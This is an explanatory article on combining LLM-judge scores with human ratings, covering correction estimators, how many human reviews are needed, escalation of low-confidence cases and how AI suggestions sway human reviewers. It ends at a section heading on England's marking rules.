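Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping the human ratings in the analysis instead of using them only to validate the judge. In this two-stage design, the judge scores all N cases and people rate a random n of them. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

estimate = average judge score over all N cases + average of (human rating − judge score) over the n reviewed cases

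Suppose a judge gives 2,000 counselling sessions an average of 3.9, and experts rate 65 of them 0.4 points lower on average than the judge did. The corrected average is 3.5. If some cases have a higher chance of selection than others, the team divides each difference by that chance, so a session with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times:

estimate = [sum of all judge scores + sum of (human rating − judge score) / chance of selection] / N

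Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predicted human ratings or the selection probabilities are correct. The team sets the selection probabilities, so it knows them exactly. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Much of the literature on LLM judges uses a closely related method called prediction-powered inference.

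### The number of reviews

The calculation starts from n*, the number of human ratings the team would need if it had no judge. For a pass rate near 50%, 200 ratings give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The other input is R², the squared correlation between the human ratings and the best prediction of them from the judge's scores. If every case has the same chance of selection, π = n/N, Kim's variance formula is:

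σ²/n* = (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ² × (1 − R²)]

The left side is the variance of an average of n* human ratings, where σ² is the variance of a single rating. On the right, the first term is the variance the team would get if people rated all N cases. The second is the penalty for relying on the judge for most of them. Since (1 − π)/π equals N/n − 1, dividing by σ² and multiplying by N gives:

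N/n* = R² + (N/n) × (1 − R²)

and therefore:

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

With n* = 200, R² = 0.70 and N = 2,000, the team needs 65 reviews (600/9.3, rounded up). As N grows, n falls toward n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, so extra judge scores cannot bring it lower than that. The table gives the reviews needed to match 200 human ratings.

| R² | 400 judge scores | 2,000 judge scores | Unlimited judge scores |
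|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

At an R² of 0.1, the judge saves almost no human reviews, however many cases it scores. Because R² is the square of the correlation, even a judge that correlates well with experts can save fewer reviews than one might expect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports a median correlation with experts of 0.69, which corresponds to an R² of 0.48. With a judge at that level, an evaluation of 2,000 cases would still need about 110 human reviews.

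Noise in the human ratings also limits how much a judge can reduce the number of reviews. The judge's R² with the ratings can be no higher than the square of the reliability ceiling, which equals the ratings' reliability. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.50, even a perfect judge has an R² of 0.50 with them and can at best halve the number of reviews. Kim assumes one rater per case and treats that person's rating as the gold standard, so the formula cannot show whether the raters are right.

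### Why high agreement may save little

For pass-or-fail verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance of the simple correction from the judge's error rates. When judge verdicts are plentiful, it comes to:

variance = (share of wrong verdicts − bias²) / n

where the bias is the share of answers the judge passes minus the true share of good answers. Without a judge, the variance of the human average is true share × (1 − true share) / n.

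The table uses the judge from the first section as an example, which accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. The last three columns give the variance multiplied by n, so lower is better.

| Good answers | Agreement with the truth | Human labels alone | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.250 | 0.190 | 0.156 |
| 90% | 88% | 0.090 | 0.116 | 0.068 |

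When 90% of the answers are good, the judge agrees with the truth more often, but the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. The weighted correction avoids this by reducing the judge's influence:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average over all cases − judge's average over the reviewed cases)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is about 0.6 in the first row and 0.4 in the second. Even with these weights, using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by 38% in the first row and only 24% in the second.

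Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than the weighted correction when the verdicts are pass or fail and people label a uniform random sample. With this correction, each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − R²) labels used without the judge. They also prove that this factor can't exceed two if the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds.

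The second row of the table is such a case, because the judge is right 88% of the time and the system 90%. Of every 100 answers, the judge rejects seven bad and nine good ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes.

When Dorner and colleagues tested judges on multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, the factor by which the judges reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed stayed below two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B instead of pass-or-fail verdicts raised the factor, but it was still below two when that model judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the limit is mathematical and applies equally to newer ones.

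Savings can be larger if judging is much easier than the task, for example because the judge has a reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to four. An exam board whose judge works from a good mark scheme may therefore save more than a laboratory that uses last year's model to evaluate this year's.

### Dividing the reviews between groups

A judge may predict human ratings well for one kind of case and poorly for another. Kim considers two groups of 500 cases, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and again aims to match 200 human ratings. The design with the fewest reviews uses 33 cases from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Reviewing both groups at the same rate takes about 101. If the ratings vary equally in both groups, the best review rate for each is proportional to √(1 − R²), which makes the second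 group's rate almost twice the first's.

The saving is small, but a bad split can add many reviews. Reviewing 150 cases from the first group and 45 from the second also reaches the target, but that takes 195 reviews, almost as many as without a judge. Kim finds that the best split saves up to 12.9% when the two R² values are 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3.

These totals are for one average over both groups. If the groups are, say, speakers of two languages, and an exam board needs an equally precise average for each, it has to apply the formula to each group separately. That requires 59 reviews in the first group and 160 in the second.

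The judge's scores can define the groups. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with a simple version of this. The evaluation team sorts the cases by judge score into, say, ten groups and draws a random sample from each in proportion to its size. It then averages the human ratings, weighting each group by its size. The judge's scores affect which cases people review but aren't included in the average.

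The researchers tested this on existing collections of human labels, mainly with judges from Mistral and Qwen, and compared it with more complicated methods. When people labelled a quarter of the cases, the best fixed correction described above reduced the squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. Giving some groups more reviews than their size called for sometimes helped more but sometimes increased the error, because human ratings can vary a lot among cases that the judge scored confidently.

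One adaptive method used the results of earlier reviews to choose later ones. It beat its own control for 18 of 19 question-answering systems but beat the simple method for only four.

### Planning for a new domain

All these calculations need R² in advance, and a team that takes a judge into a new domain doesn't know it. An R² from the old domain may be much too high. Suppose a team expects 0.7, reviews 65 of 2,000 cases, and the true value is 0.3. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what those reviews are worth:

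effective number of human ratings = n / (1 − R² × (1 − n/N))

This is the equation above, solved for n* instead of n. Here it gives 92 instead of the planned 200, and the margin of error for a pass rate near 50% grows from seven points to ten. The estimate is still unbiased as long as the reviewed cases are a random sample from the new domain. The team will also see the problem in its results, because the confidence interval will be wider than planned, whereas a team that reuses an old correction without new ratings gets no such warning.

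A small pilot study may give only a rough estimate of R². If 30 pilot cases give an R² of 0.70, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.85, assuming roughly normal scores. For 2,000 cases and a target of 200, the number of reviews needed would then range from 34 to 113. Kim suggests planning with a low R² or trying a range of values. Planning for an R² of 0.3 would require 145 reviews.

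Confidence intervals can be less reliable when pilot labels both guide the later sampling and count in the estimate. In one set of tests of this approach by Liu and colleagues, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time.

Arawjo offers several practical rules, based on simulations and built into a free software package called evalstats:

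- People should label at least 30 random cases for each system, topic or group in the comparison. The software reports no corrected statistics below 15.
- Developers should tune the judge's prompt on other cases. Even informal changes after looking at disagreements make the judge seem better on the labelled cases than it is.
- A judge is worth using if R² is at least about 0.4, where human labels count for roughly 1.5 times their number. Below about 0.2, the team should analyse the human labels alone.

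Thirty human labels are enough for the method to work, but too few for a precise answer. With 300 judge scores and an R² of 0.4, the estimate is about as precise as one from 47 human ratings alone, so a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A decision about clinical use would usually need far more labels.

Arawjo also shows how a well-validated judge can produce a false finding. Trained raters had scored 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six inexpensive judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, and compared the averages with the human scores on 30 random essays per topic. Weighted kappa was 0.66, which many researchers would accept.

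The judges' uncorrected scores nevertheless showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The judges had scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. After correction with the 120 human scores, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 repetitions with different random essays, the corrected analysis found a false difference 5% of the time, the rate such a test is designed to allow.

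Better agreement doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In the simulations, false findings on five-point scales were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a small, consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real effect when the judge's scores have less random error.

Teams that continually evaluate new cases need people to keep rating some of them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that human sampling could gradually fall to zero only if the LLM judge were perfect, and even a very accurate judge can't reproduce every individual preference.

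### Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

The release of a model may depend on whether its failure rate is below a set limit, such as 10%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. People label a small sample, which shows how often the judge flags real failures and how often it wrongly flags good responses. For a system exactly at the limit, the judge should then flag:

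false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × limit

Suppose people label 500 responses and find 40 failures. The judge flags 36 of the failures (90%) and 23 of the 460 good responses (5%). At a failure rate of 10%, the limit in this example, it would flag 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 13.5% of responses. The test lowers this threshold to allow for chance. If the judge has scored 10,000 other responses and the team accepts a 5% risk of passing a system with a 10% failure rate, the threshold falls to 11.7%, and the system passes only if the judge flags fewer than that. Most of this allowance comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, so scoring more responses with the judge would barely change it.

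This judge adds very little to the test, even though it looks good. A condition that Feng and colleagues derive implies that a system with a true failure rate of 8% is about as likely to pass with the judge as it would be in a test on the 500 human labels alone. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of good responses, the human labels alone would give the better test. The weighted correction uses the same data more efficiently, and with the original judge it would make the 500 labels as informative as nearly 1,000 would be alone.

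In experiments with Llama judges on toxic comments and unsafe responses, prediction-powered methods usually did better too. The main advantage of the test by Feng and colleagues is showing the judge's error rates, which helps a team decide whether to replace the judge.

As with the correction by Lee and colleagues, the error rates used have to match the judge's error rates on the responses under test. If the judge detects only half of the failures in a new domain, a system that fails 14% of the time will have about 11.3% of its responses flagged and will usually pass. The judge may also be worse on some parts of the evaluation set than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that this can make results biased or unstable, and offers a version of its method that allows error rates to differ between parts.

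Feng and colleagues' theorem on controlling wrongful passes includes an error term that disappears only as the labelled sample grows, so it is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they describe. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for very small samples or rare failures, and failures are often rare in safety testing.

### Sending individual cases to people

A random sample is a poor way to find individual errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 20 dangerous doses that the judge had passed, a random sample of 65 answers would miss all 20 about a quarter of the time and would usually catch only one or two.

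*Trust or Escalate* uses the judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to accept, an approach called selective evaluation. People first label a few hundred cases. The team then starts with the strictest confidence cut-off and calculates an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people when its confidence is above that cut-off. The team lowers the cut-off step by step as long as this limit stays within the error rate it will accept.

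When a judge's confidence in a case is below the cut-off, the case goes to a stronger judge with its own cut-off. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the case gets no verdict. In high-stakes evaluation, that case would go to a person.

The experiments used three judges, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, all now old. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the judges settled 56% of the cases, which would have left 44% for human review. They reached the target in 91% of 1,000 repetitions, in line with the method's promised rate of 90%. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 would have left only 10% of the cases for human review, but this reached the target in only 42% of repetitions.

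Those cases also tend to be harder for people. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority answer when the judges gave no verdict, compared with 90% when they gave one. Reviewers of escalated cases may therefore make more mistakes than they did in the validation study.

Strict error targets require many labelled cases. To show with 95% confidence that the judge is wrong in fewer than 1% of the cases it keeps (those above the cut-off), a team needs a random sample of 299 such cases with no errors. The result applies only to cases like the labelled ones, and a judge's confidence can be misleading in a new domain.

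The benefit of escalation depends on how many of the judge's errors are among the escalated cases. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 items and gets 80 wrong. The team escalates 200 items to human reviewers, who fix 90% of the errors they see and add none. The number of errors left is 80 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the 80 errors that were escalated).

| Share of the 80 errors escalated | Errors reviewers see | Errors fixed | Errors left |
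|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 14 | 66 |
| 40% | 32 | 29 | 51 |
| 60% | 48 | 43 | 37 |
| 80% | 64 | 58 | 22 |

Escalating 200 random items would include about 20% of the errors, so a confidence score that flags only 20% of them is useless for choosing which 200 items to review. If a judge's confidence score flags 60% of the errors in its original domain but only 20% in a new one, reviewers do the same amount of work and leave 66 errors instead of 37. Reviewing 400 random items would still leave 51.

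A team can also choose cases for human review by how serious an error would be, instead of by the judge's confidence. An exam board could send every script within two marks of a grade boundary to an examiner, because a small error there changes the grade. A hospital could have a clinician check every answer that recommends a dose. That rule would send all 20 dangerous doses to a clinician, however confident the judge was. Such rules can be expensive, and they miss serious errors of a kind nobody expected.

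### Estimating an average when some cases were escalated

Escalated cases can't replace a random sample. Suppose all 80 errors in the example are answers that the judge wrongly passed, so it passes 680 of the 1,000 when only 600 deserve it. Suppose also that 48 of the errors are among the 200 escalated items and that reviewers catch all 48. If the team corrects only those errors, it will report a pass rate of 63.2%, which is too high. If it assumes that the other 800 items have the same 24% rate of wrong passes as the escalated ones, it will report 44%, which is far too low.

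Some LLM judges give no verdict when their confidence is low. Dorner and colleagues also point out that if how often this happens depends on how well the evaluated system performs, leaving those cases out biases the comparison between systems.

The team can solve this problem by also reviewing a random sample of the items it did not escalate. If reviewers check 100 of the remaining 800, they should find about four wrong passes. Each item had a one-in-eight chance of selection, so those four represent 32 among the 800. Adding the 48 from the escalated group gives 80 wrong passes, which brings the estimated pass rate to the correct 60%. The estimate has a margin of error of about three percentage points because reviewers checked only a sample of the 800.

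The same sample can be used to test the escalation rule. If the rule catches 60% of the errors, 4% of the remaining items will be wrong, compared with 8% if it does no better than chance. A sample of 100 is too small to tell these rates apart reliably, but about 200 would usually be enough. In a new domain, the team should check this sample before relying on the judge's verdicts for the other items.

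## What human reviewers add, and how they go wrong

The calculations in the previous section assume that a human rating is independent of the judge's score, and the escalation example assumes that reviewers fix 90% of the errors they see. How well these assumptions hold depends on who the reviewers are and what they see before they decide.

### Four arguments for human review

Human reviewers may catch errors that the LLM judge shares with the model it scores, have knowledge of the field that the judge lacks, and notice problems that nobody foresaw when writing the rubric. Experiments can test whether they do. A person can also answer for the result, but experiments can't settle who ought to be responsible for a decision.

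*Catching One in Five* (2026) compares LLM judges with human review of AI agents that handle live transactions, and its title refers to how little the judges caught. It also cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Claude detected far fewer real errors in model responses than people did. Such a comparison can only include failures that people found, so it can't show how many both people and LLM judges missed.

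*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) measured how often people are right where a model is wrong. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online answered questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading of long texts and detection of deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which is about 29% of those the model got wrong. In the deception tasks, people noticed social manipulation and familiar signs of fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. None of the participants were chosen for expertise, so qualified reviewers might catch more of the model's errors.

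The dietitians and psychologists in the study by Szymanski and colleagues showed what domain knowledge can add. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that domain knowledge may be most of what reviewers add. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking with a language model did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one turn were less likely to answer correctly, though they may have talked longer about harder questions. The original result could have arisen because participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. If so, people's advantage will shrink as models learn more.

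The evidence on unforeseen cases comes from work by Shankar and colleagues (2024) on "criteria drift", as described in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on evaluation practice. People refine their criteria as they grade, and some criteria occur to them only after they have seen particular outputs. This helps a team improve its rubric, but early and late ratings then follow different standards, so the team has to re-rate the early cases once the rubric is settled.

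Human review provides accountability only if the reviewer is a real check on the judge. A reviewer can make an automated decision more acceptable without making it more accurate. In *Putting a human in the loop*, an experiment on automated advice, participants chose an algorithm over an equally accurate person in 66% of cases, even when they had to hand over the decision completely. Letting them adjust the algorithm's recommendation raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but human involvement lowered accuracy.

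### Labels suggested before people decide

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main part used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people labelled each quote with themes such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels, one as plain text, one as text marked as coming from AI, and one already highlighted on the form.

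| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least four people also chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions didn't save time, although the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on simple comprehension checks. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how often they adopted them.

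The distribution of labels changed too. Unassisted annotators found four quotes in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found 19, which made a rare motive look common.

The experiment had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so it can't show whether the suggestions made them worse. GPT-4's labels matched those of Llama 3.1 70B more closely (F1 of 0.62) than they matched the unassisted annotators' labels (0.47), so the assisted labels may reflect an interpretation that the two models share. Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, particularly on a less ambiguous task.

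### What happens when the judge is wrong

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), measured accuracy on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. Careful human raters had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the study used their labels as the correct answers. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for a typical person recruited online and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

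The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, rated low-confidence sentences. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of its output.

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. But they did significantly worse than people working alone on the sentences the AI had misjudged, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The only version that significantly improved overall accuracy showed people search results and quoted evidence, without any reasoning or verdict. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not lower it on those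 the AI had misjudged (64.0%, compared with 61.5%).

Quoted evidence no longer helped once raters had practice. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set. Showing raters the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the least certain sentences. Experienced reviewers may therefore need less help from the judge than beginners, and can be less accurate with it.

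Xu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. When people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside what they believed was an AI's assessment. When that assessment was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, but still by a lot.

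Explanations don't always make people over-rely on a model. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when they saw only the model's answer and 72.5% when they also saw a written explanation. They caught 47.5% of its errors. Explanations may have helped here because readers can check a logical argument from the text itself, whereas checking a factual claim requires outside evidence.

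Showing people arguments on both sides seems safer than showing them a case for one answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), an explanation in favour of the model's answer made people accept many more wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when people saw points for and against. Recchia and colleagues also found that arguments for both answers helped when GPT-4 was wrong, though not overall. In their second experiment, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

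*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings may help, based on a simulated medical task with non-experts. But the raters in the study by Jain and colleagues received several warnings that the AI could mislead them, and they still relied on it too much when they saw its reasoning and verdict.

### Why assisted review spoils a validation

If reviewers see the judge's score first, their ratings are no longer an external criterion. Suppose an expert working alone would agree with a judge on 70% of pass-or-fail verdicts. If the expert instead accepts the judge's verdict without much thought in half the cases and rates the rest independently, agreement becomes

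0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85

If chance agreement is 50%, kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.70, although the judge hasn't improved. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. For Llama, the same change raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.79.

Assisted ratings also weaken the corrections described in the previous section. In the counselling example, the experts' ratings brought the average down from 3.9 to 3.5. If seeing the judge's scores moves the experts halfway towards them, the corrected average is 3.7 instead. The confidence interval will also be narrower, because the differences between human and judge scores vary less, so the estimate will look more precise even though it is less accurate.

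Adding more reviewers won't reveal that the judge's suggested score is swaying them if they all see the same suggestion. They will agree with one another more often, which looks like better reliability. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that if the team then gives the corrected scores back to the judge as examples, the judge learns partly from its own errors.

### Blind rating, double rating and adjudication

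| Step | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A first rating without the judge's score | Anchoring on the judge | Random error and biases the reviewer shares with the judge |
| A second independent rating | Hidden disagreement between people | Mistakes that both people make |
| A decision by a third person | Slips and missed details in cases that person re-examines | Errors in cases nobody re-examines |

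Reviewers can record their own score before looking at the judge's. In two experiments, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases and gave them AI advice either before or after their own verdict. Incorrect advice affected their judgments, and according to *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, showing the advice first usually led people to agree with it even when it was wrong.

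A second look can still be useful. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about speakers' attributes, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own decisions. The model had correctly identified some examples that the annotators missed. A team can use the revised rating to correct the individual case but should keep the first rating for evaluating the judge.

A second, independent human rating shows whether a judge's low agreement with an expert is unusual. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a Llama 3 judge classified how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. On one of the main distinctions, its kappa with an expert was 0.52. A second expert, who saw neither the first expert's labels nor the judge's, reached a kappa of only 0.54 with the first. Without that second rating, the researchers could easily have blamed the judge for low agreement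 on a distinction that people also found difficult.

Adjudication, in which a third person settles disagreements, can introduce its own bias. Suppose a judge and a reviewer agree on 160 of 200 cases, and an adjudicator sides with the judge on 15 of the other 40. Agreement between the judge and the final labels rises from 80% to 87.5%. It could not have fallen, because nobody rechecked the 160 agreed cases, where the judge and the reviewer might have made the same mistake. The team can avoid this by also giving the adjudicator a random sample of agreed cases, without revealing which cases were disputed or what the judge decided.

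Blind rating is harder work, but asking reviewers for smaller decisions helps. A single score for a long answer under a complicated rubric is hard to produce and hard for others to interpret. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators labelled whole sentences as expressing an evaluation or not. The researchers couldn't tell which words had prompted each label, so they recommend having annotators mark those words.

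### Fatigue, framing and fluent text

Fatigue is a plausible cause of careless review, but direct evidence is scarce. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists fatigue among the main problems of human evaluation and recommends short sessions and checks for declining performance. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people checking an LLM's labels can slip into passive agreement as they tire. The omissions in *WhoSaidIt* occurred in batches of more than 10,000 examples, which is consistent with fatigue, but the annotators might have missed the same examples in a short session.

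A team can measure the effect by adding known errors to the review queue, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Catching 18 of 20 would suggest a detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. In the earlier escalation example, 60% of the judge's 80 errors were escalated, and reviewers fixed 90% of those, leaving 37 of the 80 uncorrected. If they had fixed only 45%, 58 would have remained.

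People's beliefs about a text's source can also affect their ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. *Label Effects* (2026) used eye tracking to show that people rely heavily on labels that present a text as human-written or AI-written when deciding whether to trust it. LLM judges also gave these labels more attention than the text itself. Because humans and LLM judges share this bias, adding a human reviewer won't remove it, but hiding the source from both can.

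Fluent writing can also mislead both people and LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that the committee marking the Polish appeal chamber exam found fundamental legal errors behind the professional style of GPT-4.1's judgments, and worried that their "deceptive fluency" could fool inexperienced lawyers. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people first, while a Qwen judge rated them far below those by GPT-5.2. The judge gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490 points and the human-written ones 310, on a scale where a gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds that the higher-rated review is preferred.

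These examples favour experts over lay reviewers for specialised content, as does Kumar and colleagues' comparison of experts and crowdworkers. But users are best placed to judge whether they find a chatbot helpful.

### When competent experts disagree

Two clinicians may give an answer different scores because one overlooked the patient's allergy, an error that a second look should settle. They may also disagree because one puts more weight on a medicine's modest benefit and the other on its side effects, and that disagreement can persist after both have read everything carefully. Unclear instructions can also divide experts, for instance if the rubric has no rule on whether to penalise an omission.

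When two experts disagree, a team can check whether they are rating inconsistently or have different priorities by asking them to explain their scores and to rate some cases again without seeing their earlier answers. An expert whose scores change is probably rating inconsistently. If both experts repeat their scores and give reasons based on different priorities, more training is unlikely to make them agree.

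*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends an expert review and a check against outside sources when reviewers disagree about something verifiable, such as a dangerous drug combination or a false legal citation. When they disagree on a subjective matter, the disagreement can be part of what the evaluation should measure.

Averages and majority votes hide disagreement among competent experts. Suppose 60% of them would pass an answer and 40% would fail it. A judge that always passes such answers will agree with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time. A judge that passes 60% of them at random, matching the spread of opinion, will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge can therefore score higher on case-by-case agreement by ignoring the minority view. To measure how well a judge reflects the range of expert opinion, researchers have to compare the distribution of its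 scores with that of the experts' scores.

Even when experts disagree, an exam needs a single mark and a hospital needs a single decision. The organisation can set a rule in advance, such as failing any answer that a qualified clinician considers dangerous. It should then validate the LLM judge against that rule and keep the original ratings so that others can see how often experts disagreed.

### When adding a reviewer lowers accuracy

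LLM judges are often more consistent than the people available to check them, as *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) notes for search results. If the judge is also more accurate than the reviewers, letting them change its scores may do more harm than good. Review improves accuracy only if

share of wrong scores × share of those corrected > share of right scores × share of those spoiled

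Suppose an LLM judge is right 90% of the time and a human reviewer corrects half of its errors. This raises accuracy by five percentage points, but the reviewer cancels the gain by wrongly overturning 5.6% of the correct scores. If the judge is right only 70% of the time and the reviewer still corrects half of its errors, the reviewer can wrongly overturn up to 21% of the correct scores before accuracy falls below the judge's own.

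In the study by Xu and colleagues, replacing all the model's answers with people's majority answers would have corrected wrong answers on 8.9% of the questions and replaced right answers with wrong ones on about 28%. Using people's answers only where confidence scores favoured them raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, too small a gain for the study to distinguish from chance. The model's confidence was a poor guide to where people could help, and on the deception tasks it was uninformative.

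*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (by 0.46 standard deviations), and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (by 0.54).

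The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covered 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The true shortfall may be smaller, because choosing the better of two noisy results after the fact tends to overstate how good it was. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks. Results varied widely, and few of these experiments are likely to have involved people checking an LLM judge.

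The case against adding a reviewer is therefore strongest under these conditions:

- The judge is more accurate than the available reviewers on the cases they would see, measured against an external criterion. Greater consistency alone isn't enough.
- Nobody can reliably pick out the cases where the reviewers would do better.
- Reviewers have no relevant information that the judge lacks, such as a patient's medical record.
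- Errors cost about the same in both directions. If missing a dangerous answer is much worse than rejecting a safe one, a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having.

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, sending only the 280 sentences where the AI was least certain to human raters raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the raters had quoted evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%, though some of those raters had more practice, which may explain part of the gain. On the 1,638 sentences where the AI was more confident, the published figures imply that it was right about 92% of the time and the human raters' majority judgment about 82%, so human review of those sentences would have lowered accuracy.

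Reviewers who are less accurate than the judge can still help by checking a random sample for unexpected failures, as long as their ratings don't automatically replace its scores. Experts can also improve the criteria instead of correcting scores. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts gave feedback on a few cases where several models disagreed, and LLMs used it to revise the labelling instructions. The revised instructions worked better than a version experts had written by hand.

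## What regulators and exam bodies require of human review

Exam authorities consider who is responsible for a mark and how a student can challenge it, as well as accuracy, so they may require human review even where an LLM judge outperforms examiners. Their rules differ widely. England's regulator does not let AI decide a mark alone, however accurate it is. Texas lets software give the final score for nearly three-quarters of the written answers in its state reading tests.

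### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

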